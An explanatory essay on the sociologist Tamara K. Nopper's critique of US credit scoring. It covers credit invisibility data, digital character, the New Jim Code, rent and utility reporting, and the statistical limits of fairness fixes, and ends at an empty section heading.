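# Tamara K. Nopper's critique of credit scoring and its place in debates on AI accountability

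## Credit scores, the scored society and Nopper's work

Tamara K. Nopper is a sociologist who argues that making credit scores fairer, or giving scores to more people, leaves in place an economy that distributes loans, homes and other necessities by score. In *Credit Scoring and the Risk of Inclusion* (2022), a statement for the US House Financial Services Committee, she asked lawmakers to consider eliminating credit scoring. A credit score is a number computed from a person's credit file to predict the chance of late payment or default, and in the United States a low score can keep someone from getting a mortgage or a cheap car loan.

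Nopper is an associate professor of sociology at Rhode Island College, according to the college and *Tamara K. Nopper*, a profile from the Center for Critical Race + Digital Studies. In an earlier podcast episode, *The Corporations Grading Your Every Financial Move with Tamara K. Nopper*, host Maurice Weeks introduced her as an assistant professor and a senior researcher at Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of data and automation. She has since left the research post, and Data & Society's *Tamara K. Nopper* lists her as an affiliate. Her doctorate is from Temple University. She studied access to capital before she worked on credit scoring. Her early research covered immigrant business owners and ethnic banking, and included a 2015 article on how Korean banks and US government agencies financed Korean immigrant businesses.

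Her main writings on credit scoring begin in June 2019 with "Digital Character in 'The Scored Society'", a chapter in *Captivating Technology*, a collection edited by the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. The chapter is about digital character, Nopper's term for a digital profile used to infer a person's character. In August 2020 the think tank Data for Progress published her report *Alternative Data and the Future of Credit Scoring*, on proposals to score people with data from outside traditional credit files, such as rent and phone payments. The House statement responds to an October 2021 hearing, and the Center for Critical Race + Digital Studies dates its publication to February 2022. In it, Nopper warns of a visibility penalty, the added risk of punishment that comes with being visible to a discriminatory system. Her later reports for Data & Society, from 2023 and 2024, are about employee wellness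 programs, and the second covers "financial wellness".

### How a credit score works

Banks, card issuers, mortgage companies and debt collectors regularly send account data to credit bureaus, which collect and sell credit files. Three bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, cover the whole country. The data arrive in standard categories, including codes that mark a payment as 30, 60 or 90 days late, as Kiviat describes in *Credit Scoring in the United States* (2019). The bureau then runs an algorithm to match each account to a person's file, but the match sometimes fails. An account with wrong or incomplete details may end up in a separate "fragment file", which leaves one person's history in two places until the bureau merges the files, according to *Data Point* (Brevoort, Grimm and Kambara, 2015), a study for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer finance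 regulator.

A credit report lists what is in a person's credit file: accounts, balances, payment history and debts in collection. A credit score is a number that a scoring model calculates from that information. The CFPB's *What is my credit score?* describes the model as a mathematical formula. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but Nopper pointed out to Weeks that a landlord who checks an applicant's credit may see the report but not the score.

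Model builders look for patterns in past borrowers' records that preceded trouble repaying. According to Brevoort and colleagues, a score usually estimates how likely a person is, relative to other borrowers, to fall 90 or more days behind on a debt within the next two years. Scores built only on bureau data rank people on fairly narrow information, since they leave out income and occupation, which lenders used to collect on application forms.

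Lenders first used credit scores to accept or refuse applicants. Kiviat writes that from the late 1980s they moved to risk-based pricing, in which nearly everyone gets an offer but people with low scores pay more. In Weeks's rough example, a car buyer with a score of 720 might borrow at about 3 percent, and one with 620 at 12 to 15 percent. Since the mid-1990s lenders have also used scoring to predict how profitable a customer will be. This differs from predicting default, because someone who carries a large balance and misses the odd payment can earn a lender more than someone who always pays in full. Some lenders ignore scores, and Kiviat cites research in which loan officers looked for the reasons behind a low score and excused it when the applicant struck them as a good person.

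FICO and VantageScore are competing brands of credit score. Fair Isaac, the company behind FICO, was founded in 1956 and began by building scorecards for individual lenders. When it first pitched the idea to 50 banks and finance companies, only one replied. The FICO score in its familiar form appeared in 1989. Credit scoring itself is older, although people often say Americans had no credit scores before then. Mortgage lending made the FICO score dominant. In 1995 Freddie Mac, which with its sister company Fannie Mae buys home loans from lenders, adopted FICO scores for judging loan quality and set 660 as the line between prime and subprime. According to a 2018 market study, which Nopper cites from Fair Isaac's own website, over 90 percent of US lending decisions used FICO scores.

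The three nationwide credit bureaus set up VantageScore in 2006 as a joint company to challenge FICO. Both brands compute their scores from the bureaus' files, so the bureaus supply FICO's maker, Fair Isaac, as well as compete with it. VantageScore made little headway in mortgages until September 2026, when the federal housing regulator let every lender that sells loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac use VantageScore 4.0, as Once (2026) reported in *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*. That month, 37 percent of applications in Fannie Mae's automated underwriting system included a VantageScore 4.0, according to Bolivar (2026) in *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore*. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had not yet approved FICO's newer model, 10T, Sinnock (2026) wrote in *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*.

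Credit scoring is respected partly because it is seen as a cure for prejudice. Into the early 1970s, some lenders awarded points by race. Kiviat cites one system that gave 7 points to a white applicant, 4 to a Hispanic applicant and none to a Black applicant. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its amendments outlawed this practice, and the rules written by the Federal Reserve favored "statistically sound" methods over loan officers' judgment. Lenders adopted scoring partly to deflect accusations of discrimination. Nopper accepts that the complaints behind these laws were valid, but in the interview with Weeks she objects that the industry used them to sell a supposedly scientific product.

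### People without a score

Adults without a credit score are either credit invisible, meaning they have no file at any of the three nationwide bureaus, or credit unscorable, meaning their file is too thin or too old to produce a score. Nopper defines a thin file as one with fewer than three sources of payment information. Each scoring company sets its own minimum, so whether a file can be scored depends on the model, and the CFPB's researchers prefer the term "unscored" for that reason. Lenders tend to treat a missing score as a sign of high risk. The law review article *Presumption of Creditworthiness* adds that landlords, utilities and employers increasingly consider creditworthiness too, so lacking a score can hurt people who never wanted a loan.

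Nopper uses the CFPB's figures of 26 million credit invisible and 19 million unscorable adults, together almost 20 percent of the adult population. The figures come from Brevoort and colleagues and describe December 2010. No survey records who lacks a credit file, so the researchers subtracted the estimated number of adults with files from the census count. They also found that about 15 percent of Black and Hispanic adults were credit invisible, compared with 9 percent of white and Asian adults, and that the gap appeared in every age group.

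The CFPB has since found a large error in the first of those numbers. Kambara (2025), writing with Cooper Luce, reports in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* that the original data left out files containing only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts, so the first study counted people with such files as having no credit record. The study also made a smaller error in the opposite direction by counting files that contained only lenders' inquiries as credit records.

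| US adults | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit invisible | 11.0% (25.9 million) | 5.8% (13.5 million) | 2.7% (7.0 million) |
| File but no score | 8.3% (19.4 million) | 12.7% (29.7 million) | 9.8% (about 25 million) |
| Scored | 80.7% (188.6 million) | 81.6% (191.3 million) | 87.5% (225.3 million) |

Nopper's total of 45 million adults without a credit score in 2010 is close to the corrected figure of about 43 million, but the correction changes the make-up of that group. Most adults without a score already had a file at a credit bureau, and the files missing from the first count consisted mainly of collections and closed accounts. Many people counted as invisible therefore had a file all along, often because of a debt that had gone bad. By 2020, the share of adults without a score had fallen to about one in eight. The correction came after Nopper's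 writings on credit scoring and gives no new breakdown by race, so the racial percentages from 2015 still rest on the faulty data.

### Citron and Pasquale's scored society

Nopper takes the phrase "scored society" from *The Scored Society*, by the law professors Citron and Pasquale (2014). They use it to describe a society in which predictive algorithms rank people and their rankings determine their opportunities in hiring, housing and insurance as well as lending. Credit scoring is their case study, and they find three faults in it.

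"The Scored Society" first criticizes credit scoring for its opacity. Scoring companies guard their formulas as trade secrets. Federal law gives people access to their scores and to a few "key factors" such as "late payment", but does not require anyone to tell them how much each factor counted. A borrower cannot find out whether using 15 percent of a credit limit is better than using 25 percent. Nopper quotes the paper's passage on this secrecy in both the 2020 report and the House statement.

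The second fault is arbitrary results. In a study of 500,000 files, 29 percent of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between bureaus. Citron and Pasquale take this as a sign that much of the scoring is arbitrary, but the cause may be differences in the bureaus' files. The CFPB notes that a score can depend on which company compiled the credit history. According to a magazine report that Citron and Pasquale cite in a footnote, about 70 percent of the spread remained after the bureaus adopted VantageScore, which applies one formula to all three sets of files. The distinction may not matter much to a person refused a loan, but it matters for the remedy, because auditing the formula would not fix inconsistent data.

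Their evidence for the third fault, disparate impact, is more mixed. They cite a settlement in which Allstate agreed to pay millions of dollars over insurance scoring that plaintiffs said had harmed about five million Black and Hispanic customers. An Ohio study they rely on also concerns insurance scores. They also suggest that a model may give lower scores for migratory or low-paid service work, but this fits older application scorecards better than today's bureau scores, which omit occupation. Their argument about feedback holds up better. If discrimination makes it harder for people to pay their bills, the late payments enter the model as neutral facts and lower their scores, even if no one has written biased code. The low score then raises the price of the next loan, which makes default more likely.

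Their remedies adapt due process, the legal principle that people should get notice of a decision against them and a chance to contest it. Citron and Pasquale divide scoring into four stages and attach different safeguards to each:

- When a firm gathers data on more than 2,000 people, they should be able to inspect and correct the data and learn who supplied it.
- The calculation should ideally be public, with closed expert review where a trade secret deserves protection.
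- People should receive notice when a firm passes their scores or data to someone else.
- Scoring systems should need licenses and audits before anyone uses them in critical settings such as employment, insurance and health care.

Under Citron and Pasquale's proposal, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, would examine the data, source code and programmers' notes, run hypothetical cases to look for bias, and publish its assessment. Individuals would get an audit trail of the inferences behind their scores and an interactive tool showing how an event such as paying a bill 60 days late would change their score. In response to the objection that openness would let people game the system, Citron and Pasquale concede that some indicators would lose predictive power once everyone knew them, but argue that the signals in a credit history are costly to fake. They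 also suggest a "public option", a government scoring system that could start with an experimental set of loans.

These safeguards would make scoring accountable. Citron and Pasquale ask at one point whether such secretive, all-seeing judgment is appropriate at all, but they design their safeguards on the assumption that scoring will continue. Nopper also wants stronger regulation, but she asks why people should need a score. Suppose a woman loses her job, pays three bills late and is later refused an apartment because of her score. Under Citron and Pasquale's scheme, she could check the three entries, see how much each one lowered her score, and know that a regulator had tested the model for racial bias. If the entries were correct and the model passed, the refusal would stand. Nopper would still object, because she thinks a decent economy would not make housing depend on a record of how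 someone got through a period without wages.

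## Digital character and the New Jim Code

The woman in that example lost her apartment over late payments, which were at least a record of how she had paid her bills. Nopper's concept of digital character is about profiles that draw on much more of a person's life. In her 2019 chapter, she defines digital character as a digital profile "assessed to make inferences regarding character", specifically a person's "credibility, reliability, industriousness, responsibility, morality, and relationship choices". She repeats the definition in her 2020 report and applies it to online lenders that look at applicants' social media activity and other online traces.

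### Judging borrowers by their online lives

Her examples are three start-ups that *Mother Jones* described in 2013. LendUp, a San Francisco lender, checked how many friends applicants had on Facebook and Twitter and how often they interacted, and took an active social life online as a sign of stability. Neo looked at the number and quality of an applicant's LinkedIn contacts to estimate how quickly the person would find work after a layoff. Moven, in New York, also drew on social networks in its loan decisions. Neo's reasoning is partly economic, because useful contacts may help someone return to a salary sooner. The link between chatting often on Facebook and repaying a loan is less clear, so LendUp's rule comes closer to judging the applicant's character.

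The two companies also gave this information different weight. LendUp added it to ordinary credit score data, according to Adweek's *How Social Networks Can Augment Your Credit Score*. Neo, a car lender, used job history and LinkedIn connections instead of FICO scores, according to NGPF's *Question of the Day* (2015), a post from a personal finance education group.

"Relationship choices", the last item in Nopper's list, mattered most at Lenddo, which made small loans in developing countries. Wei (2016) writes that Lenddo reportedly scored people on their education, jobs, number of followers, who their friends were and information about those friends. A score like this can penalize careful borrowers for the money troubles of the people around them. In *Credit Scores Could Soon Get Even Creepier and More Biased* (2019), Eveleth reported that Lauren Saunders of the National Consumer Law Center,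 an advocacy group, warned the US Treasury in 2015 that the practice could lead to discrimination against minority borrowers compared with white borrowers with the same credit scores.

Digital character differs from a credit history in both the data used and the conclusion the lender draws. Someone who has never borrowed may have no credit file but ten years of posts and contacts online. Like a credit score, a judgment of character predicts whether someone will pay, but it also gives a reason, such as that they are reliable. In practice, many people blur this distinction by reading a low credit score as a sign of irresponsibility.

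Lenders judged character long before they had computers. According to Kiviat, agents of the first consumer credit bureaus asked around about people's debts and habits such as drinking and gambling. Eveleth quotes a credit reporter in Buffalo, New York, who in the 1880s advised "prudence" in large transactions with "all Jews". *All Data is Credit Data* places the newer companies in this tradition because they too claim to understand a borrower's "true" character. Lenddo's website even quoted the banker J. P. Morgan on the importance of character in judging creditworthiness, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

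Credit reporters relied on the opinions of people who knew the applicant. Newer lenders use digital profiles, which draw on things the applicant wrote or clicked for other reasons, often with no idea that a lender would look. Software can also apply one rule to every applicant. But Nopper's definition would also cover a loan officer who judges an applicant by scrolling through their Facebook page.

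In *Alternative Data, Credit Scoring, and Financial Freedom*, a talk that Data & Society released as a podcast episode, Nopper explained how companies such as FICO treat credit as a matter of personal responsibility and use that idea to justify more surveillance. The companies present the extra data as a response to past discrimination. She told Eveleth that scoring people's online behavior suggests they could control it and make themselves "more lendable". Eveleth doubts borrowers have this control, because the software may pick up signals they never think about. Borrowers can post more carefully, but they cannot easily change their zip code or which college they attended.

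### Benjamin's New Jim Code

Ruha Benjamin edited the book containing Nopper's chapter and published her own book, *Race after Technology*, the same year. In it, Benjamin (2019) uses the term New Jim Code for technologies that reproduce existing inequities but that people promote and see as more objective or progressive than earlier discriminatory systems. The name alludes to Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the American South. Benjamin argues that automation can hide and speed up discrimination even when no programmer is racist.

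One of Benjamin's examples is an insurance adjuster who looks up credit scores, enters the numbers and thinks of it as "just doing her job". The adjuster may bear no one ill will, but Benjamin argues that she can still perpetuate historical racism because she takes no account of how US housing and economic policies deliberately concentrated wealth among white Americans. Credit scoring also has the reputation for neutrality that the New Jim Code requires. Benjamin asks people to be suspicious when someone promises that a system will be "better, faster, fairer", though she does not think that every predictive technology has racist effects.

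Benjamin quotes Nopper's definition of digital character in the first chapter, while discussing social credit, meaning schemes that rate people's general conduct and reward or restrict them accordingly. She starts with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which everyone rates everyone else and a woman needs a higher score to get an apartment. Her next example is China, where, in her 2019 account, company rating schemes treated long hours of video games as a sign of idleness and buying diapers as a sign of responsibility. The people in someone's network could also affect the score. Benjamin then uses Nopper's work on online lenders to show that companies also produce and rely on profiles of character.

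Benjamin then argues that scores measure how well people conform to accepted ideas of good behavior, rather than any inner quality. She adds that dominant groups usually decide what earns credit, so a scoring system can automatically pass on their advantages. Neither claim is part of Nopper's definition, which lists the traits that lenders try to infer and does not mention race.

Benjamin also extends the argument to class, caste, gender, religion and disability. A scheme that lowers the scores of people who spend much of their time at home could penalize someone with a chronic illness, and a reward for buying diapers favors parents over people without children. She imagines a US version that awards points for diapers bought in the suburbs and deducts them for the same purchase in a poorer part of a city, but offers no evidence that any American lender has done this.

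The argument about conformity fits a points system better than it fits most credit models. In a points system, someone has to decide that diapers earn points and video games lose them, and that decision can reflect one group's ideas about family and leisure. When a company trains a model on past loans, the weight of each item depends on how earlier borrowers repaid, so the company could say that it is predicting repayment, not judging how people should live. This does not refute Benjamin's argument because, as Citron and Pasquale pointed out, late payments can carry the effects of discrimination into a model. But that unfairness comes from unequal circumstances, not from anyone's preferred way of life.

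### How much lenders used social media

Some of the alarm about social media scoring went beyond what lenders were doing. In 2015 the *Financial Times* ran an article headlined "Being 'wasted' on Facebook may damage your credit score". According to the retelling in GBH's *Could Your Social Media Footprint Step on Your Credit History* (2015), FICO was looking at a range of data for people without credit histories, from card repayments to information they volunteered on Facebook. That is far short of adding Facebook data to the score that most lenders buy.

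*Don't let the hype over "social media scores" distract you*, by the research and advocacy group Upturn, makes this objection directly. It responds to headlines about a "Facebook credit score" with "Not exactly", and objects to the impression that lenders, landlords and employers were constantly using secret scores of this kind. It does not deny that companies were trying to sell such products, and describes a start-up that offered landlords reports on applicants' personality traits and financial stress, which also noted whether an applicant had mentioned a pregnancy.

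Douglas Merrill, the head of ZestFinance, which sold alternative credit models, also had doubts. He told Eveleth that social media data "doesn't work in credit" and called it "just plain creepy". Lenders also face legal obstacles. An industry report described in PYMNTS's *Can Alternative Data Move The Dial For Financial Inclusion?* says that lenders must be able to show consumers their data and let them dispute and correct it. It also warns that a quick look at a Facebook profile can reveal a person's race, religion or marital status, which lenders may not consider. That ban comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, not the Fair Credit Reporting Act, as PYMNTS states.

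In July 2020, Data for Progress asked likely voters about adding social media activity to credit reports, and Nopper published the results in her report. Only 26 percent were in favor and 62 percent were against, although the question mentioned the claim that the data would help people with limited credit histories. Respondents under 45 favored the idea by 49 percent to 40 percent. Women were more opposed than men, and Nopper wonders whether they feared that others would use their posts against them.

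The objection weakens any claim that social media scoring was common in American lending. Nopper's examples are three start-ups from a single article, published seven years before she cited it. Her definition does not depend on how many lenders fit it, but the concept is less important if few do. If digital character meant only the scoring of Facebook profiles, it would mostly describe a short-lived experiment.

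But lenders can learn a lot about people without reading their posts. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues studied the information people leave behind when they visit or register on a website. Using more than 250,000 observations, they found that even simple details of this kind predicted default at least as well as a credit bureau score, and about equally well for customers whom the bureaus could not score. One such detail was the customer's type of phone. Eveleth notes that iPhone users were more likely to repay than Android users.

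This may not count as digital character. An iPhone may simply mean that its owner has more money, and a lender can use that correlation without judging the owner's morals. Under Nopper's definition, the lender would have to treat the phone as evidence of reliability or some other trait. Her worries about surveillance and race apply either way, because details like these can stand in for wealth or race even when nobody judges the owner's character.

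More recent figures suggest that alternative data has become fairly common, though they do not show how much of it comes from social media. In 2024, 43 percent of lenders used some kind of alternative data alongside credit scores, according to Contrary Research's *Nova Credit*, a company profile written for investors. VantageScore's *Mining Data to Uncover Worthy Borrowers Shut Out by Credit Scores* describes two main approaches. One uses records of the money going in and out of a borrower's bank account. The other applies AI to a broad mix of information, which may include the mileage on a used car the borrower wants to buy.

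Nopper's concept may now matter most for bank records. These show income and regular bills, which bear on whether someone can afford a loan. They can also show payments to a bar or a casino, so a lender could learn what the old credit bureaus' agents had to ask the neighbors. A lender that penalizes a borrower for a small weekly casino payment they can easily cover is judging character in Nopper's sense, rather than estimating what they can afford from their total income and spending.

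Borrowers may be unable to tell which of these is happening. In UGA Terry College of Business' *How social media posts could affect credit scores*, researchers warn that people do not know which nonfinancial information goes into their alternative scores, or whether it contains errors. The researchers say this information could include college grades and social media activity.

### Credit scores beside sentencing and policing software

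Benjamin borrows Nopper's term and builds a broader argument about scoring on it. Eveleth, writing about bias in AI, quotes Nopper as an expert on what alternative data could do to borrowers, including her warning that immigrants who start using banks also become "more visible and more trackable". Neither takes up a call to end credit scoring. Both were writing in 2019, before Nopper asked in print whether credit scoring needed to exist. Eveleth comes closest. She ends with Nopper's complaint that politicians wanted to regulate online lenders but not end that kind of lending, and Nopper's question about why people find it so hard to imagine alternatives.

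Writers on algorithms often discuss credit scores together with software used by courts and the police. Benjamin lists employers who check credit scores next to judges who use automated risk assessments for sentencing and parole. She argues that such programs can sift far more data than a person can, but may also reproduce old inequalities while looking objective. The methods are comparable, since a lender and a judge may both rely on a prediction from other people's records, but the stakes are different because a judge can send someone to prison.

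*Captivating Technology*, the book in which Nopper's chapter appeared, makes a similar connection. It also has a chapter on predictive policing, and its publisher describes its subject as technologies that began in policing and prisons and then spread to places such as hospitals, schools and banks. Credit scoring did not begin there, since Fair Isaac built its first scorecards for lenders, so any likeness between credit scoring and these technologies must be in how they work and whom they harm.

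Nopper links credit data to punishment in a different way through the visibility penalty. In her House statement, she ties the risk to how racism, and anti-Black racism in particular, has shaped who gets punished. She does not discuss court or police software there, and neither the statement nor the 2020 report covers advanced AI or AI alignment.

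## Why fairer or wider scoring leaves the system in place

The visibility penalty is one step in a longer argument that Nopper makes in her House statement and in the interview with Weeks. (Data & Society's page dates the statement to February 16, 2020, which must be a mistake, because that is before the hearing it discusses.) She does not number the steps, but they run roughly like this:

1. Credit scores reflect existing racial gaps in income, wealth and loan terms.
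2. Adding alternative data makes more people visible to the same system, which can then penalize them.
3. Companies that compete to sell scores profit from "inclusion", whether or not borrowers do.
4. Adding data or people therefore leaves scoring, and its power over people's lives, in place.

Nopper makes this argument about alternative data. The same reasoning applies to any change to a score's data, model or cut-off that reduces disparities between groups but keeps the score. Nopper does not extend it this way herself, and neither text discusses cut-offs or statistical tests of fairness.

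Making credit scoring fairer or extending it to more people leaves the system in place almost by definition, because people would still be scored. The disagreement is over how much such reforms could help and how much harm would remain.

### Where low scores come from

When Weeks asked why Black Americans have lower scores, Nopper pointed to income and wealth. Someone with no savings and no relatives who can help is more likely to miss a payment when money runs short. She added that lenders often charge Black borrowers higher interest, which leaves them with less money for other bills.

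*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) linked credit bureau records to census forms and tax returns for more than 25 million people. In 2020 the average credit score was 719 for white adults and 621 for Black adults, a gap of 98 points.

Their findings fit Nopper's explanation less well. By age 25, 69 percent of Black adults had a payment at least 90 days late on their credit reports, compared with 31 percent of white adults. Few people that age have a mortgage or car loan, where loan officers have the most room to discriminate. Most of the late payments were on credit cards, student loans, and phone, utility or medical bills, which have largely standard terms.

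Income also explains only a small part of the racial gap in delinquency. In a revised version of the study, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) found that each additional percentile of income rank went with a 0.35-point lower chance of serious delinquency. White adults ranked about 16 percentiles higher than Black adults, so income could account for about 5.5 points of the 37-point gap. The researchers estimated that income, income histories and wealth together explained at most 10 to 35 percent of the gaps by race, class and hometown. They also examined money from family and friends, the safety net that Nopper stresses, and thought it unlikely to explain the gaps fully.

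Childhood surroundings mattered more. Children who moved to counties where people usually repaid their debts became more likely to repay as adults, and the effect grew with each year they spent there. The effect held even for those who did not go on to earn more. So unequal circumstances affect scores, as Nopper argues, but current income, wealth and loan terms explain less than she suggests. Higher wages might therefore narrow the gap in scores less than she would hope. Universal health care, which she also wants, could act more directly, because medical bills were the second most common source of serious late payments among 30-year-olds.

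### One tenant's late heating bills

Suppose a tenant with a credit score of 680 pays two winter heating bills more than 30 days late and catches up by summer. The gas company waits for payment and never cuts her off. Most electric and gas companies report an account to the credit bureaus only after sending it to collections or writing it off, according to the National Consumer Law Center's brief *Full File Utility Credit Reporting* (2026). Her late payments don't appear in her credit file, and her score stays at 680.

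Now suppose the company starts full-file reporting, sending the bureaus every payment, on time or late. The tenant pays as she did before. FICO has indicated that a single payment 30 days late can lower a score by as much as 60 to 110 points, according to NCLC (2013). A 60-point drop would take her to 620, from the "prime" range into "near prime". At the average rates that Bakker and colleagues cite for those ranges, a five-year, $20,000 car loan would cost her about $28 more a month, or $1,708 in all, leaving her less money for the next winter's heating.

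Wider reporting can penalize people by making their late payments visible to lenders. Nopper notes that a utility may tolerate a late payment without cutting off service, but a credit file would still record it. She also asks how reporting would affect people who dispute a charge. In the interview, she gives the example of landlords who allow tenants an extra month to pay, and worries that reporting would make such arrangements stricter.

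A white tenant with the same two late bills would lose the same number of points, but the penalty falls more heavily on groups that are more often behind. In September 2020, about one in four Black and Asian renters and one in five Latino renters said they were not caught up on rent, compared with one in nine white renters, according to NCLC's *Even the Catch-22s Come with Catch-22s* (2022). The same brief quotes an account of landlords automatically rejecting people over one late rent payment, even when their scores were decent.

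But staying out of full-file reporting does not hide people from the bureaus altogether. If the tenant never caught up, the company could send her account to collections, and the debt would appear on her file. Bakker and colleagues found that collections on nonmedical bills, mostly for phone, television, electricity and gas, were the most common source of serious late payments among 30-year-olds. Under the present arrangement, many people's files already include their worst payments but not their good ones, so her neighbor gets no benefit from paying every heating bill on time.

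### The case for reporting more payments

Supporters of inclusion begin with the disadvantage of having no credit score. Nopper agrees that it is a disadvantage, and quotes a source saying that lenders "almost always" reject such applicants. A record of on-time rent could help someone who has never borrowed. Reporting rent need not expose late payers either, because under positive-only reporting the bureaus receive only the on-time payments. In the tenant's case, they would receive records of the ten on-time months but not the two late bills.

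Many renters could gain from having their rent payments reported. Toh (2026), in *Building Credit with Rent Data*, used a Federal Reserve survey to estimate that 43 percent of US renters have a low credit score or none but had not fallen behind on rent. They could see relatively large improvements whether landlords reported all payments or only on-time ones. Another 17 percent have a low score or none and had fallen behind. They might gain modestly if landlords reported only on-time payments, but some would lose if landlords reported everything. Renters who had trouble getting mainstream credit were more likely than other renters to be in the first group (48 percent to 40 percent), but also far more likely to be in the second (31 percent to 9 percent). The study projected these effects from people's own estimates of their credit scores and did not measure actual changes.

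A randomized trial by the Urban Institute, a research organization, gives more direct evidence. It compared renters whose rent payments were reported to the credit bureaus with renters who had not yet started reporting. Reporting helped tenants with low scores or none reach scores above 601, according to NLIHC, a housing advocacy coalition. But Toh cautions that the renters in past studies of rent reporting were not representative of US renters.

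The main figures on utility and phone bills come from PERC, a research group. PERC (2013) describes its method as adding these payments to real credit files, then comparing the resulting scores with a year of actual repayment. Its 2006 and 2012 reports found that the added data raised credit acceptance for 8 to 10 percent of consumers, and for nearly double that share of Black, Hispanic and low-income consumers, according to *PERC Study on Expanding Credit Access for Credit Invisibles*, a page from the business information trade group BIIA. This method only estimates what lenders would do with fuller files, so a trial that followed real loan applications would be stronger evidence.

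Positive-only reporting addresses much of the worry about a visibility penalty, though Toh notes that a landlord may guess from missing months that a tenant paid late. She also notes that in earlier studies many renters still had subprime scores after their rent was added. NCLC opposes compulsory full-file utility reporting but does not object when customers choose to take part. Nopper also raises consent, and she makes most of her case about the penalty by asking what inclusion might do. The evidence suggests that the effect of inclusion depends heavily on which payments companies report and who decides.

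Wider scoring has a more basic limit, because most people already have scores. Bakker and colleagues found that among 35-year-olds with census records in 2020, 93 percent of Black adults and 96 percent of white adults had one, but the two groups' average scores differed by nearly 100 points. Scoring the people who lack a score could help them a great deal and still leave most of the racial gap in place.

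### Companies that sell inclusion

Nopper also asks who profits when more people have scores. In 2017 Senators Tim Scott and Mark Warner introduced the Credit Score Competition Act, and Scott said they wanted Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to consider "more inclusive methodologies". VantageScore backed the bill, and its chief executive, Barrett Burns, said competition would "improve fairness, transparency, and inclusiveness". Nopper suspects that this language had more to do with competition against FICO than with the racial wealth gap. Lenders buy the scores, and she quotes Amy Traub of the think tank Dēmos, who points out that borrowers cannot opt out or choose another company.

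The sales pitch has become more common since then. GlobeSt's *TransUnion Finds Rising Demand for Rent Payment Reporting as Scores Improve* (2025) reported that 13 percent of renters had their payments reported that year, up from 11 percent in 2024. It also covered the July 2025 order that made Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accept VantageScore 4.0. That November, VantageScore's *New Analysis Finds Millions of Renters Become Mortgage Eligible* (2025) promoted the benefits of counting on-time rent, citing the company's own analysis of more than 600,000 renters using data from Esusu, a rent-reporting company.

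The renters could still benefit, since a company can make money from a change that also gets someone a mortgage. But the company's financial interest is a good reason to want evidence from people who are not selling the score. In 2022, for example, VantageScore reported that its 4.0 score predicted late payments without racial bias, using the racial makeup of ZIP codes in place of each person's race. Bakker and colleagues reproduced the result and found that it came mainly from the use of ZIP codes. When they used individuals' own race, people of different races with the same score fell behind at different rates.

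Nopper quotes a different objection by Chi Chi Wu of NCLC, who argues that sending more data to the three bureaus gives them more power over people's financial lives. That would be true even if every renter's score went up.

### Fairness by the numbers

An invented example shows what a fairness fix can achieve. Two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 loan applicants. The score sorts them into a low-risk band, where 5 percent default, and a high-risk band, where 30 percent default. The lender accepts everyone in the low-risk band and refuses everyone else.

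| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk applicants, accepted | 800 | 400 |
| High-risk applicants, refused | 200 | 600 |
| Applicants who would repay | 900 | 800 |
| Refused applicants who would repay | 140 | 420 |
| Share of good payers refused | 15.6% | 52.5% |

The score is equally accurate for both groups, since within each band people from either group have the same chance of default. Even so, the lender turns away more than half of the people in group B who would have repaid.

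The lender would have to accept about 422 of group B's high-risk applicants to bring that group's rate down to 15.6 percent. About 296 of them would repay and 127 would default. The lender would also refuse every high-risk applicant in group A, so two people with the same score would get different answers because of their group. US law generally forbids this when the groups are racial. If the lender instead accepted the same share of high-risk applicants from both groups, it would refuse fewer good payers overall, but group B's rate would stay about 3.4 times as high as group A's until the lender accepted everyone. The lender could also equalize the rates by refusing 350 low-risk applicants from group A, but that would not help anyone in group B.

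Better data could let the lender approve more good payers with fewer added defaults. Suppose rent records divided group B's 600 high-risk applicants into 300 with a 10 percent chance of default and 300 with a 50 percent chance. If the lender approved the safer 300, it would add only 30 defaults, and the share of group B's good payers it refused would fall to about 19 percent. This is a strong argument for alternative data when the data can separate people this well. But the lender would still refuse 150 people in group B who would have repaid, and all 2,000 applicants would still need a score.

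In the Weeks interview, Nopper mentions "predatory inclusion", which means giving people access to something they were once denied, but on harmful terms. That could happen here too if a lender covered the 127 extra defaults by charging the newly accepted borrowers more. The acceptance rates would look fair even though the borrowers who had been shut out were paying for the change.

### Two definitions of bias

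The example separates two meanings of a fair score. If Y = 1 means that a borrower falls seriously behind and S is the score, a score is calibrated when, for every value s:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, group A) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, group B)

In other words, people with the same score carry the same risk. Balance starts from what people later do. Among those who repay (Y = 0), it requires the average score to be the same in both groups, and likewise among those who fall behind (Y = 1):

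E(S | Y = y, group A) = E(S | Y = y, group B)

Bakker and colleagues tested VantageScore 4.0 for both calibration and balance and got opposite results. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 percent of Black borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47 percent of white borrowers, so Black borrowers' scores were too high by the calibration standard. But among people who did not fall that far behind, Black borrowers had started with scores about 70 points lower than white borrowers, which made their scores too low by the balance standard. Even among people with no recorded late payment between 1997 and 2020, Black borrowers' scores in 2012 were about 13 points lower on average.

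No adjustment can fully correct both problems. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that when groups repay at different rates, a score can satisfy both definitions only if its predictions are perfect. Using race to predict repayment would widen the Black-white gap from about 100 points to about 130, the researchers estimate. Narrowing the gap without changing repayment would worsen the calibration problem. The researchers conclude that removing both biases requires removing the underlying differences in repayment.

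This result is the best support for Nopper's conclusion, and it comes from researchers who do not argue for an end to scoring. It also lends some support to the visibility penalty, because a more accurate score could be a lower one for many Black borrowers. Partial fixes may still have value, since a lender could choose to accept more good payers and bear the extra defaults. The result also does not settle whether low scores cause later missed payments by making credit more expensive, which the 2025 version leaves for future work. In the 2026 version, Bakker and colleagues focus on calibration and move the balance results to an appendix, so the main text now contains much less about the people who repaid despite low scores.

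### Loan officers and algorithms

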